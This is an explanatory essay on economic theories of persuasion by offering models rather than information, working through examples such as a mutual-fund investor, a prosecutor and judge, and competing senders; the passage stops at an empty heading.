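# Persuading people by offering them models of the world instead of information

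## How does offering a model differ from offering information?

Economic theory has mostly treated persuasion as a matter of information. A sender knows something or can find it out, and chooses what a receiver gets to see. Over roughly the last decade, economists have also begun to study senders who add no facts but offer a new interpretation of facts the receiver already has. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, call this "model persuasion" and the older kind "information persuasion."

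A 1960s advertising campaign for Avis, a car-rental company that trailed far behind its rival Hertz, illustrates the idea. According to Time's *Advertising Trying Harder*, Avis's advertising agency asked the company's president whether it had newer cars, more locations or lower rates. It had none of these. The conversation led to the slogan that Avis was only No. 2, and so tried harder. Anyone who followed the business already knew the ranking, and might well have taken it as a sign of second-rate service. The advertisement invited customers to see it as a reason to expect more effort from the staff.

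Avis's rentals rose 28% after the campaign began, but it is hard to say how much of the increase the slogan caused. Avis and the agency also lectured employees in 300 cities and made them use checklists to catch dirty ashtrays and empty tanks, and the company's president more than doubled the fleet in a little over two years. Some of the new customers may have come because Avis had more cars and kept them cleaner.

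### Bayes' rule and the place of the model

Economists use the standard theory of how evidence should change beliefs to separate a change in the facts from a change in how people interpret them. Schwartzstein and Sunderam illustrate it with an investor, Pat, who is deciding whether to invest in an actively managed mutual fund. The fund is either good, meaning it will beat a passive index fund, or bad. These two possibilities are called states. Pat's prior, the probability he gives to "good" before seeing any data, is 20%. The data are last year's return, which was high.

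Pat cannot get from the return to a belief about the fund without a further ingredient, a likelihood function, which gives for each state the probability of each thing he might have observed. Pat thinks that a good fund has a high year 75% of the time and a bad fund 25% of the time. In this literature a "model" is a likelihood function of this kind. Bayes' rule then combines the pieces into a posterior, the probability after the data:

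P(good | high return) = P(high return | good) × P(good) / P(high return)

Of 100 funds like this one, 20 are good, and 15 of those have a high year. The other 80 are bad, and 20 of those have a high year. So 15 of the 35 funds with a high year are good, and Pat's posterior that this fund is good is 43%. He invests only at 50% or more, so he doesn't invest.

Pat's posterior can also change when the prior and the return stay the same and only the model changes. If he came to think that bad funds have a high year just 10% of the time, the funds with a high year would be 15 good ones and 8 bad ones, his posterior would be 65%, and he would invest. If he came to think that one year's return is pure luck, equally likely to be high or low for any fund, his posterior would go back to his prior of 20%. In both cases, his belief changes without any new information about this fund.

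### The prosecutor and the judge

Persuading with information changes the data the receiver sees but not the likelihood function used to interpret it. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked how much a sender can influence a receiver this way if the receiver makes no mistakes. In their example, a prosecutor and a judge both start from a 30% probability that the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and values the two equally, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth. He designs the investigation (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, what to ask an expert witness) and must by law report the full outcome. The judge knows how he designed it and why.

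Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead her to convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can do better with a less informative investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones, and clears the rest. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the 70 innocent. An incriminating report therefore leaves the judge believing there is exactly a 50% chance that the defendant is guilty, and she convicts because Kamenica and Gentzkow assume she breaks ties in the prosecutor's favor. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent. She is certain that the defendants she acquits are innocent, but the evidence against those she convicts is only just enough to persuade her.

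No investigation does better than 60%, because the judge's posteriors, weighted by how often each report comes up, must average to her prior. Here the average is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a set of posteriors with this property "Bayes plausible". By Bayes' rule, the posterior on guilt after a report, times the probability of that report, equals P(report | guilty) × P(guilty). Over all reports, P(report | guilty) sums to one, so the total is P(guilty), which is the prior.

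So the prosecutor cannot make the judge more suspicious on average. If some reports raise her belief, others must lower it. If she needs a posterior of at least 0.5 to convict, and her posteriors must average 0.3, she can convict at most 0.3/0.5, or 60%, of the time. If she required 75%, she would convict in at most 40% of cases, and if she required 90%, in at most a third. The prosecutor can produce any distribution of posteriors with the right average by choosing a suitable investigation.

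Having to report everything does not hurt the prosecutor. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender gains at least as much under this arrangement as in any other game of communication with a rational receiver, including games in which he can stay silent or lie and incur a penalty. The 60% is therefore the most he could achieve by offering information.

But the ceiling holds only if the judge updates using the probabilities that really generate the reports. Suppose she requires 75% certainty and has come to believe that this investigation incriminates only one innocent person in seven, when the true figure is still three in seven. An incriminating report now raises her probability of guilt to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%, and she convicts. Because the investigation itself hasn't changed, such reports still arrive in 60% of cases. Her posterior therefore averages 0.45 instead of 0.3, and she convicts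 in 60% of cases, though with the right model she would never have convicted in more than 40%.

### What the framework holds fixed

Kamenica and Gentzkow hold the receiver's model fixed. Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe their work as the mirror image, because their sender supplies a model and takes the receiver's information as given. They point out that the receiver in the older theory is "dogmatic" that her model is right, so nobody can persuade her to change it. Aina makes the same distinction in *Tailored Stories*. Her sender cannot change the signal or the process that generates it. He can only suggest how to interpret the signal, and he must do so before he knows what it will be.

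The set of states that the receiver thinks possible stays constant too. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior, so if she gives a state zero probability, no evidence can raise that probability. If she observes something that her prior and model together rule out, the formula requires dividing by zero and gives no answer. Kamenica and Gentzkow avoid this problem by assuming a prior that gives every state some probability.

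A person can also be unaware of a state, which is different from thinking it impossible. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson imagine someone deciding whether to go to the cinema, who considers that tonight's film may be in French or German and may be a thriller or a comedy. Then it occurs to her for the first time that it could be a drama. Bayes' rule describes how to update when she learns that something she already had in mind is true. Here her list of possibilities has grown instead, and the standard theory has no rule for how her old probabilities should change to accommodate the new one.

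Researchers have developed four accounts of how a sender might change what the older theory holds fixed:

- The sender can propose a model that makes the known data less surprising than they are under the receiver's default model, the one she would use if nobody suggested another.
- The sender can overturn her worldview, as in Galperti (2019), in *Persuasion*, by confronting her with evidence that contradicts it, so that she has to replace her prior and not merely update it.
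- The sender can raise a possibility that she had not considered.
- The sender can tell a new causal story about correlations she already knows, which is how Eliaz and Spiegler (2018), in *A Model of Competing Narratives*, represent disputes over public policy.

The ways of offering a model overlap, and some also supply new facts. Changing a worldview usually takes evidence, but it differs from the prosecutor's case because Bayes' rule cannot describe the receiver's response. In *Causal Persuasion* (2026), the sender reveals variables the receiver was unaware of and a causal model that links them, so one message offers both a new possibility and a new story.

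Models and information are also hard to distinguish in ordinary speech. When an estate agent tells a buyer that prices in a neighbourhood are high because of the schools, the buyer may already know about both the prices and the schools, so the agent adds only an explanation. Or the buyer may treat the remark as testimony from someone who has watched the market for years, in which case it is information. Batmanov and Galaty (2026) have registered an experiment, *Experiment on Narratives and Information in Persuasion*, to distinguish the two by separately varying what senders know and how they may communicate it.

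### Model, frame and narrative

"Model" is the most exact of the three words that recur in this literature, but it has two uses. Schwartzstein and Sunderam use it to mean a likelihood function, while Eliaz and Spiegler use it to mean a causal model, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. A causal diagram fitted to data also yields probabilities, but it implies in addition what would happen if someone intervened to change one of the variables. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026) note in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* that a likelihood function over several variables is impractical to convey, whereas people can tell each other what causes what.

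"Frame" is a looser term. Schwartzstein and Sunderam use it for what a sender does to data by proposing a model, and for advertisements that present known features of a product favorably. *Online Appendix* gives it a more technical sense, splitting the effect of persuasion on the receiver's welfare into two parts. The "information component" is what she would gain by moving from her default model to the true one. The "framing component" is what changes when she holds the sender's model instead of the true one, and on average it is zero or a loss, because no model leads to better decisions than the truth. The label "information component" can mislead, because she receives no new data in that step either and is better informed only in the sense that she interprets the data she already has correctly.

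"Narrative" has no agreed meaning. Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, collect several definitions from economists. Robert Shiller uses the word for stories that interpret economic events and spread like diseases. Roland Bénabou and his co-authors include any signal, story or heuristic that might change how someone weighs private benefit against social cost, a definition broad enough to cover plain information. Barron and Fries find that most of the definitions share the idea of sense-making, and they offer "a causal explanation that makes sense of a collection of events" as a starting point. They also suggest a crude test: a narrative explains why something happened, while a mental model explains how something works. Eliaz and Spiegler concede that the word is vague and that any formal version leaves much of it out. In *False Narratives and Political Mobilization* (2022),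 they and Simone Galperti write that such a fluid notion "naturally invites diverse formalizations."

The two formal accounts of narratives that have attracted the most attention also make different assumptions about why people accept a narrative. Schwartzstein and Sunderam represent narratives as likelihood functions and assume that people adopt the narrative that best explains the facts, whereas Eliaz and Spiegler represent them as causal diagrams and assume that people adopt the one that promises the most appealing future.

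## How can a false model beat the true one on the same data?

A receiver who adopts whichever model best explains the facts can often be persuaded by a false one. The process that really produced the facts may have made them unlikely, and a sender who has already seen them can design a model under which they were likely. In a 2021 article in the *American Economic Review*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam work out when this succeeds and how far it can shift a receiver's beliefs.

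### The adoption rule

The sender and the receiver share a prior and have seen the same data. The sender also knows the true model and the receiver's default. The receiver knows only her default, and she doesn't think of other models by herself. Once the data are in, the sender proposes a model, and she compares its fit with that of her default. To find a model's fit, she takes the probability it gives to the data in each state and averages these probabilities, using her prior as the weights:

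fit = sum over all states of P(data | state) × prior probability of the state

If the proposed model fits the data at least as well as the listener's default, she adopts it instead. She then correctly applies Bayes' rule with the new model and takes the action that is best for her given the posterior. Only her way of choosing a model departs from the standard theory.

A patient who has no idea how to read a test result has no default model to compare with her doctor's explanation. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's framework, such a receiver accepts any model she is willing to consider. Another receiver's default may be the true model, perhaps because a consumer watchdog has explained it to her. She may still choose a false model after comparing the two on the same data.

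### Two failures, then three successes

An investor is deciding whether to back an entrepreneur's sixth startup. His first two failed and the next three succeeded. Before looking at this record, she regards every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Her default model, which is also the true one, is that all his startups have the same success rate.

If that rate is θ, the probability of two failures followed by three successes is (1 − θ)²θ³. The true model's fit is the average of this probability over all rates from 0 to 1, which is 1/60, or 1.7%. With a flat prior like hers, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the next startup succeeds at the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of startups plus two. Three successes in five give 4/7, or 57%.

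The sender wants her to invest, so he tells her that the entrepreneur's success rate changed after the second failure and that only the last three startups are relevant to the next one. In his model, the old and new rates are independent draws from the same flat prior. The average of (1 − θ)² is 1/3 and the average of θ³ is 1/4, so the model's fit is 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, or 8.3%, which is five times the fit of the true model. She adopts the sender's model and, from three successes in three startups, forecasts a 4/5, or 80%, chance that the next one will succeed.

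The sender could have placed the change elsewhere, and the same arithmetic gives the fit and the forecast for each choice:

| Startups that count | Fit | Forecast for the next startup |
|---|---|---|
| All five (the true model) | 1/60 | 57% |
| Last four | 1/40 | 67% |
| Last three | 1/12 | 80% |
| Last two | 1/36 | 75% |
| Last one | 1/60 | 67% |

Every false model fits the data at least as well as the true one. A constant success rate has to account for both the failures and the successes, and even the best-fitting constant rate, 60%, gives this sequence a probability of only 3.5%. A model in which the rate changes can combine a low rate early with a high rate later.

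Under this rule, a simpler model can beat a more complicated one. If the record consisted of only two failures, a model with one constant rate would have a fit of 1/3, while a model that drew a new rate for each startup would have a fit of 1/4. Because fit is an average over the prior, extra flexibility raises it for some data and lowers it for others. The sender has seen the data, so they know where flexibility raises the fit.

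### The claim that is too good to be true

Pat, the fund investor from the previous section, is harder to fool. With his prior of 20%, the fit of his default model to last year's high return is 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 25% = 35%. Under that model, the return raises his belief to 43%, still below the 50% he needs to invest.

A broker who wants Pat to invest might try the boldest claim, that high returns prove a fund is good. Under this model, all good funds have a high year and no bad funds do. Since only 20% of funds are good, only 20% would have a high year, which makes the return Pat saw more surprising than it was under his default model. He rejects the claim. He would also reject the weaker claim that bad funds have a high year 10% of the time, because its fit of 23% is still below his default's. He would accept that returns are pure luck, which has a fit of 50%, but that model would not persuade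 him to invest.

The broker does best by still claiming that good funds always have a high year but conceding that bad funds have one often enough to raise the fit to 35%. If x is the chance that a bad fund has a high year, then 0.2 + 0.8x = 0.35, so x is 18.75%. Pat then puts the probability that the fund is good at 0.2/0.35, or about 57%, and invests.

If Pat's prior were 10%, the broker couldn't get him to invest with any model. Pat's default model would have a fit of 30%, so the broker could raise his posterior to at most 0.1/0.3, or 33%.

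Rarer data would help her. Suppose returns can also be very high, and under Pat's default model, 15% of good funds and 5% of bad ones have such a year. The ratio is still three to one, so a very high return is no better evidence than a high one, and Pat's 20% prior again rises to 43%. But the default's fit is now only 7%, while the claim that a very high return proves the fund is good still has a fit of 20%. Pat therefore adopts that claim and becomes certain that the fund is good.

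### Fit and movement

Schwartzstein and Sunderam define the movement of a belief as the largest ratio, over all states, of posterior to prior probability. They prove that the best possible fit for any model that leads to a given posterior is one divided by the movement.

The proof takes a few lines. Under any model, Bayes' rule gives

posterior = P(data | state) × prior / fit

for each state, which rearranges to

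P(data | state) = fit × posterior / prior

By Bayes' rule, the probability a model gives the data in any state equals the model's fit times the ratio of posterior to prior in that state. This probability cannot exceed one, even in the state where the ratio is largest. That largest ratio is the movement, so the fit is at most 1/movement. The sender can always reach this limit by setting P(data | state), for each state, equal to the ratio of the desired posterior to the prior, divided by the movement. These numbers all lie between 0 and 1, and together they form a model that produces the desired posterior and has a fit of exactly 1/movement.

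Since the receiver insists on a fit at least as good as her default's, the sender can bring her to a posterior only if, for every state,

posterior ≤ prior / fit of the default

If the receiver will consider any likelihood function, which Schwartzstein and Sunderam call being "maximally open to persuasion," the persuader can bring her to any posterior that meets this condition. Pat starts at 20% and his default model has a fit of 35%, so the broker can raise his belief to at most 20%/35%, or about 57%, as he did above. Persuading Pat to invest requires raising his belief from 20% to at least 50%, a movement of 2.5. A model that does this can have a fit of at most 40%, so the broker would fail if Pat's default model fit the return better than that.

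If a model makes the data strong evidence for a state the receiver thought unlikely, it must also imply that such data are rare. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of a basketball player who makes one free throw. Nobody can persuade an audience that this shows he is the next LeBron James. Free throws go in all the time, but they would almost never go in if only players of that caliber made them.

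The limit is much looser for beliefs the receiver already leans toward. Pat thinks 80% of funds are bad, and dividing that by the 35% fit of his default model gives more than one, so there is no upper limit on his belief that this fund is bad. A rival of the fund could tell him that only bad funds have high years, perhaps because they take reckless risks. That model has a fit of 80%, and accepting it would leave Pat certain that the fund is bad despite its excellent year. A real investor would probably refuse to consider such a model. Schwartzstein and Sunderam say that maximal openness is unrealistic, and they assume it to isolate the effect of the fit requirement.

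Looking up how common high years are would not help Pat either. If he found that 35% of all funds have them, he could reject any model that implied a different figure, but the broker's best model implies exactly 35%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that, in general, knowing how often each kind of data turns up does not protect a maximally open receiver facing a single sender. She is protected if she knows how the data relate to the outcome she cares about, for instance if she is sure that an entrepreneur who succeeds once is more likely to succeed again.

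### A forecast of 99%

The entrepreneur's investor ended up at 80% because she considered only models in which the success rate changed at some point. If she were willing to consider any model, the entrepreneur could get her to 99%.

Her prior spreads evenly over all success rates, and the fit of her default is 1/60, so under the limit the sender can multiply the probability of any range of rates by up to 60. He does best by moving all of her belief to rates above 59/60, the top sixtieth of the scale, where the average rate is just over 99%. He can do this with a model in which entrepreneurs with a success rate above 59/60 always begin with two failures and three successes, and nobody else ever does.

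The true forecast for an entrepreneur who has failed twice and done nothing else is 25%. The default model has a fit of 1/3, so the sender can propose that the top third of entrepreneurs always fail twice at the start and others never do, which raises the forecast to 83%. This model is absurd as stated, but milder versions are familiar. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that founders and venture capitalists often describe early failures as the source of later success. They quote Bill Gates and Paul Allen on an early firm that "wasn't a roaring success" but prepared them for Microsoft.

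With a receiver this open, the highest forecast is one minus half the fit of the default, so the content of the record matters only through that fit. Two successes and two failures fit the default equally well, so both lead to 83%. One of each, in either order, has a fit of 1/6 and leads to 92%. A single success has a fit of 1/2 and leads to only 75%, so the sender does better with an entrepreneur who has failed twice than with one who has succeeded once. Every two-startup record leaves the investor above the 50% she started from, so her beliefs rise on average. The prosecutor in the previous section could not raise the judge's beliefs on average, because the judge knew how he had produced the evidence.

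### Why more data can help the sender

A longer record gives a receiver more to learn from, but it also makes any particular record less likely under her default, which loosens the limit on the sender. The net effect depends on how much of the record is open to interpretation. Schwartzstein and Sunderam call data ambiguous if the receiver will consider many models of them, and unambiguous if she will consider only the true one.

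Pat's fund illustrates both effects. Suppose he has two years of returns, a low year followed by a high one, and his default treats the years as independent. Good and bad funds both produce this record with probability 0.75 × 0.25, or 18.75%, so his posterior equals his prior of 20%. The fit of his default is also 18.75%, which means it has fallen below 20%. The broker can now claim that good funds always have a low year and then a high one, and that bad funds never do. This claim has a fit of 20%, so Pat adopts it and becomes certain that the fund is good. The low year made the fund look worse under the true model, but it raised the broker's ceiling from 57% to 100%.

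Now suppose that Pat won't listen to any reinterpretation of the low year. He updates on it with his default model, which lowers his belief that the fund is good to 7.7%. The broker can then reinterpret only the high year. Starting from 7.7%, the default model gives a high year a probability of 29%, and the highest posterior she can reach is 27%. If he were open to reinterpretations of both years, she could raise his belief to 100%.

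Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove a general version. If the unambiguous data accumulate while the ambiguous data stay fixed, the sender eventually loses the ability to induce any given false belief. If instead the ambiguous data accumulate while the unambiguous data stay fixed, he can eventually induce any belief that the unambiguous data have not ruled out. A long political career is ambiguous in this sense, so a candidate and her opponents can tell many different stories about it. An age of 29 is unambiguous evidence against a candidate for American president, because the Constitution sets a minimum age of 35 and no story about her record can change that.

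This result relies on a very open receiver, but the pattern also holds when she is less open. Schwartzstein and Sunderam simulated a coin with a fixed chance of heads and a sender who could claim only that a certain number of the most recent flips counted. The receiver had the true model as her default. The sender's advantage still grew with the length of the record, because a longer record contains more streaks to choose from. Knowing the true model protected the receiver when heads were rare, but did little for her when the coin was close to fair. The advantage disappears if the sender may discard only the first one, two or three flips, since those hardly matter in a long series. More data therefore helps him only if the number of models the receiver will consider grows with it.

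*Informing agents amidst biased narratives* (Jain, 2023) studies a well-meaning sender who decides what data to release, knowing that a biased narrator will then interpret the data for a receiver who picks the best-fitting model. Releasing everything can leave the receiver worse off than releasing less, which complicates the usual case for disclosure.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam consider a biased sender who can gather data as well as interpret them, and whose payoff rises with the receiver's belief but at a diminishing rate. If he must reveal whatever he collects, he wants as much ambiguous data as possible, all of it irrelevant, and no unambiguous data. When an irrelevant fact can take any of five equally likely values, each value has a fit of 20% under the true model, which is enough for a sender to move Pat's belief from 20% to certainty. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, by contrast,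 had to run an investigation that was relevant to guilt.

### Receivers who need to be told

The theory makes the receiver naive in several ways, some more important than others. One is that she never comes up with a rival model herself. Schwartzstein and Sunderam compare her to an audience member at a comedy club, who can tell whether a joke is funny but could not have written it.

Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, considers a sender who holds a set of facts and wants to know whether some selection of them would raise a receiver's belief in a claim above a given threshold. A proposed selection is easy to check, but finding one that works is hard because each added fact can change the significance of all the others. He concludes that the problem is NP-complete, so no method can solve every case quickly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. He treats choosing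 a model for public facts as the same kind of problem. His proof has a gap, because in the cases it constructs the sender can do no better than report every fact, and that strategy is easy to check. The conclusion still holds, because it can be proved by a reduction from vertex cover, another standard hard problem.

Even so, the result concerns the hardest cases. It explains why a juror cannot assemble a defense from hundreds of exhibits, but not why an investor would fail to notice that five startups might split into a group of two and a group of three. In the investor's case, the receiver's dependence on the sender is an assumption.

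### No opinion about models in advance

The receiver also has no prior over models and judges them only by how well they fit the data. This amounts to giving equal prior weight to every model she has heard and none to the rest, then choosing the most probable. But people often find a story implausible before they check it against the data. Schwartzstein and Sunderam suggest that one could allow for this by letting her assign a prior weight to each model once she has heard it.

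In the entrepreneur example, the false model fits five times as well as the true one, so she would keep the true model if she initially thought it more than five times as plausible. Someone who had heard many founders say they had turned a corner might well think so. But a fixed difference in initial plausibility offers less protection as ambiguous data accumulate, because the fit of the default model keeps falling, while a sender with enough freedom to choose his model can keep its fit high.

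### Skeptical receivers

The receiver ignores the sender's motives as well. Schwartzstein and Sunderam defend this by citing evidence that people make too little allowance for the incentives of those who advise them, but they also work out what happens if she does make an allowance. When a proposed model is the one that suits the sender best among those she has heard, their skeptical receiver reduces its fit by some percentage before comparing it with her default. Her limit becomes

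posterior ≤ (1 − discount) × prior / fit of the default

Pat needs very little skepticism to resist the broker. She can bring him to 57% and he invests at 50%, so any discount above 12.5% is enough to stop him from investing. The entrepreneur's investor needs much more skepticism. The model in which only the last three startups count fits five times as well as the true model, so she would have to discount it by more than 80% to reject it. Skepticism therefore works best where the sender had little room to persuade anyway.

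The receiver's discount also has a drawback, because she applies it equally to honest senders who stand to gain from being believed. If the discount is high enough, she will accept models from an interested party only if they leave her close to her prior, and she will reject a salesman's explanation of the evidence even when it is correct and his product really is better. The sophisticated receiver in *Causal Persuasion* is stricter still and accepts a causal claim only if the data exclude every alternative.

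### Fitting after the fact

More seriously, the receiver doesn't take into account that the sender chose his model after seeing the data. Scientists call this problem data mining, and some now register their hypotheses in advance to avoid it.

In the entrepreneur example, we can separate the effect of hindsight from the effect of luck. Suppose the investor realizes that the sender would have placed the change wherever it fitted best, and so considers the broader hypothesis that the success rate changed once, with equal probability after the first, second, third or fourth startup. The fit of this hypothesis is the average of the four fits in the table, about 3.8%. That is still 2.3 times the fit of the true model, compared with five times for the sender's model. The sender's hindsight accounts for the difference, and the remaining advantage is luck, because the sequence happens to look like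 the record of someone who improved.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam apply the theory to two real cases. The first is technical analysis. Technical analysts look for patterns in share prices, and often draw a "support" level at which a price tends to stop falling and a "resistance" level at which it tends to stop rising. An investment adviser drew these levels after the fact for about three weeks of Amazon's share price in January 2019. A model with those levels fitted the prices more than four times as well as a random walk, in which the price is equally likely to rise or fall each day.

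The other case is Jim Collins's *Good to Great*, a management book from 2001. Collins picked 11 companies because their shares had done exceptionally well for 15 years, then looked for what distinguished them. Schwartzstein and Sunderam compared two models of the companies' returns. In the default model, the average return never changed. In the other, it changed in the year Collins said the companies made the leap. On the roughly 30 years of data that Collins used, the model with a leap fitted over eight times better than the default. When they added almost 20 more years, it fitted 23% worse. The companies' returns averaged about 6% a year before the leap, 23% in the 15 years after it, and about 5% after that.

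The natural way to guard against hindsight is to test a sender's model on data that arrive after he proposes it, but he may then change the model. Two of the 11 companies, Circuit City and Fannie Mae, failed. Collins replied that a long winning streak is worth studying even if the company later abandons what made it win, and he later wrote a book about corporate decline, *How the Mighty Fall*. A receiver could demand that a sender's later models be consistent with his earlier ones. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that this demand doesn't constrain him if she is maximally open to persuasion and acts only once, at the end. He can begin by saying that the early data were inevitable and that there is nothing to learn from them yet, and then say whatever he likes later. New data would constrain him more if he had to state his model before they arrived and couldn't propose another afterward.

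### Selecting and averaging

Finally, the receiver selects one model and drops the other, whereas a standard Bayesian who was unsure which model was right would keep both and weight them by their probability given the data. In the working-paper version, Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that this averaging sometimes makes her more vulnerable to persuasion.

Consider the broker's claim that high returns prove a fund is good. Pat rejected it because its fit was 20%, against 35% for his default. If he averages the two models instead, he gives the claim a weight of 20/55, or 36%. The fund is certainly good under the claim and good with a probability of 43% under his default, so his posterior is 0.36 × 100% + 0.64 × 43%, or 64%. This is higher than the 57% the broker could reach with a less crude story when Pat selected the better-fitting model.

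The comparison changes with how well the default explains the data. These are the highest beliefs a sender can induce in a receiver who is open to any model:

| Case | Under the default | If the receiver selects | If the receiver averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund, high return, prior 20% | 43% | 57% | 64% |
| Fund, high return, prior 10% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Fund, very high return, prior 20% | 43% | 100% | 85% |
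| Entrepreneur's next startup | 57% | 99% | 90% |

A receiver who averages the models always gives some weight to both her default and the sender's model. A receiver who selects one model can dismiss an extreme model entirely when her default fits fairly well, but she abandons the default entirely when it fits badly. Averaging therefore limits the worst deceptions but makes mild ones easier. Either receiver becomes easier to persuade as her default explains the data less well. However, the averaging receiver here gives the two models equal weight before she looks at the data, and a strong prior in favor of the true model would protect her more than averaging does.

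### If the sender may also choose the prior

All these limits depend on the receiver having a prior that the sender cannot change. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show what happens when the sender can propose a prior along with a model. The broker could tell Pat that 99% of funds are good and that every fund, good or bad, was bound to have a high return last year. If Pat used the proposed prior to judge the model, it would fit the data perfectly, and he would end up believing with 99% probability that the fund is good. The same trick works for any belief and any data, so fit no longer limits how far the sender can move the receiver's beliefs.

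Schwartzstein and Sunderam do not count this as model persuasion, because the sender asserts a conclusion without using the data. A prosecutor could win by declaring the defendant guilty without mentioning the evidence. They accept that it may describe people who have not thought about a question enough to have a prior, including participants in some laboratory experiments. But they think most people who make real decisions know something that a sender's assertion alone cannot override. Pat's 20% is close to the actual record. They cite Morningstar figures showing that 24% of actively managed funds had beaten comparable passive funds over the previous ten years.

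That defense raises another difficulty, because if Pat's prior comes from the past returns of many funds, those returns are data too, and the broker could offer him a model of them. She might say that the last decade was unusually good for passive funds and is a poor guide to the next. Whether she can do this depends on which data Pat will let her reinterpret, which the theory takes as given. Schwartzstein and Sunderam acknowledge that anyone applying the theory has to decide what belongs in the data and what in the prior. If Pat lets the broker reinterpret the record of the whole industry, neither his 20% nor the 57% ceiling limits her any longer.

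## What happens when several models are on offer?

The adviser who drew support and resistance levels on Amazon's share price expected it to rise. Another analyst looked at the same prices, saw a pattern called a "head and shoulders", and recommended betting on a fall. Schwartzstein and Sunderam use this disagreement to illustrate how models compete. In their theory, a receiver adopts whichever model fits best among those she hears and her own default, so each sender's model has to fit better than his rivals' models as well as the default.

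### Why rivals explain everything in hindsight

On her own, the broker could use a model with a fit of 35% to raise Pat's estimate of the chance that the fund is good from 20% to 57%. If the fund's rival tells him that only bad funds have high years, Pat switches to that model because its fit is 80%. To win him back, the broker needs a model with a fit above 80%, which keeps his estimate below 0.2/0.8, or 25%. The rival can reply with a model that has a fit of 90% and lowers his estimate to 11%. The broker can beat that model too, but only with one that leaves his estimate below 22%.

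Each reply brings the two sides closer to saying that every fund, good or bad, was bound to have a high year. That model has a fit of 100%, so no model can fit better, and it leaves Pat at his prior of 20%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that such contests end at the receiver's prior when she is maximally open to persuasion, at least one sender always gains when her estimate rises, and another always gains when it falls. At any other belief, one of those senders would have a reason to propose a better-fitting model.

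The entrepreneur's investor therefore goes back to 50%. Alone, a sender who wanted her to invest could get her to 99%, and an opponent could get her below 1%. When both are present, she learns nothing from the five startups, although the true model would have taken her to 57%. On balance, competition helps her here, because 50% is much closer to 57% than 99% is. She would lose more if the record were strong evidence, since the senders would neutralize that too.

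Senders who agree don't cancel each other out in the same way. If two brokers both want Pat to invest, he may end up at 57%, as he would with one broker. In general, the sender whose conclusion is closest to what the receiver already believes has the advantage, because he can offer a model that fits better.

When senders compete with information instead of models, a rival can reveal an unfavorable fact that one sender hides, and a receiver who knows how to interpret both senders' facts can use them together. Economists have often found that such competition pushes receivers toward the truth, although *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* identifies settings in which senders reveal less when there are more of them, leaving the receiver worse off. A rival's model, by contrast, replaces the one the receiver was using instead of adding to what she knows. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that a correct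 belief that survives competition among one group of senders may not survive when another sender joins. They also show that once the receiver's prior is the only possible outcome, it remains so however many senders join.

They cite a 1986 *Wall Street Journal* column by Vermont Royster as a description of the result. Royster observed that whatever the stock market did, "somebody will have a ready explanation." They also suggest the result may explain why opinions on subjects such as climate change hardly move despite so much argument, even though field studies have found that a short conversation with a single persuader can change minds. The theory predicts both facts, but so would a simpler account in which people avoid arguments they dislike and forget the ones they hear.

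The complete return to the prior also depends on the receiver being willing to consider any model. Suppose the entrepreneur's investor will consider only models in which his success rate changed at most once. The model that counts only the last three startups fits best among these, so an opponent can't beat it and her forecast stays at 80%. In another of Schwartzstein and Sunderam's examples with a limited set of models, competition moves the receiver only part of the way toward her prior. Competition can also distort how she weighs the evidence. If a company's earnings have only one interpretation and its share price has many, rival senders lead her to disregard the price and rely too heavily on the earnings.

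### The truth-teller who bends the model

A consumer watchdog might only want the investor to hold the correct belief. If the watchdog states the true model, a rival only has to match its fit of 1.7%, which is how the forecast got to 99%. The watchdog can do better by proposing a false model that leads to the same belief as the true one.

This is possible because Bayes' rule depends only on the ratios between the probabilities that a model gives the data in different states. Multiplying all of them by the same number above one raises the fit and leaves the posterior unchanged. Under the true model, even an entrepreneur with the best-fitting success rate, 60%, has a 3.5% chance of this record, so the watchdog can multiply every probability by 29. The record is then certain for a 60% entrepreneur and 29 times as likely as before for everyone else. The investor's forecast is still 57%, but the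 fit has risen to 48%.

A rival who wants a higher forecast must now match 48%, so he can multiply the probability of any range of success rates by at most 1/0.48, or about 2.1. He does best by moving all her belief to the top 48% of the scale, where the average success rate is 76%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report the same 76% for a "strategic truth-teller", and 99% for one who insists on the true model.

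In Pat's case, the same method stops the broker completely. The true probability of a high year is 75% for a good fund and 25% for a bad one. The watchdog multiplies both by 4/3 and tells Pat that good funds always have a high year and bad funds have one a third of the time. This model leaves Pat with the correct belief, a 43% chance that the fund is good, and its fit is 47%. Any model that raised his belief further would fit worse. But the watchdog could not protect him from the rival who says that only bad funds have high years, because that model's fit is 80% and no model that leads to 43% can match it.

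Schwartzstein and Sunderam conclude that people who will only use accurate arguments are at a disadvantage. A climate scientist, for example, may be less persuasive if they admit that some short-term variation in temperature is probably noise. It is more persuasive to say that meaningless data were inevitable than to say, truthfully, that they were random.

Distorting a model to give someone the right belief about one set of data can mislead him about the next. The watchdog's model leads Pat to the right belief about the current fund, but under that model good funds never have a low year. If he keeps the model and next looks at a fund that had a low year, he will conclude that it is certainly bad, although the correct probability that it is good is 7.7%.

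### Pat and Oscar

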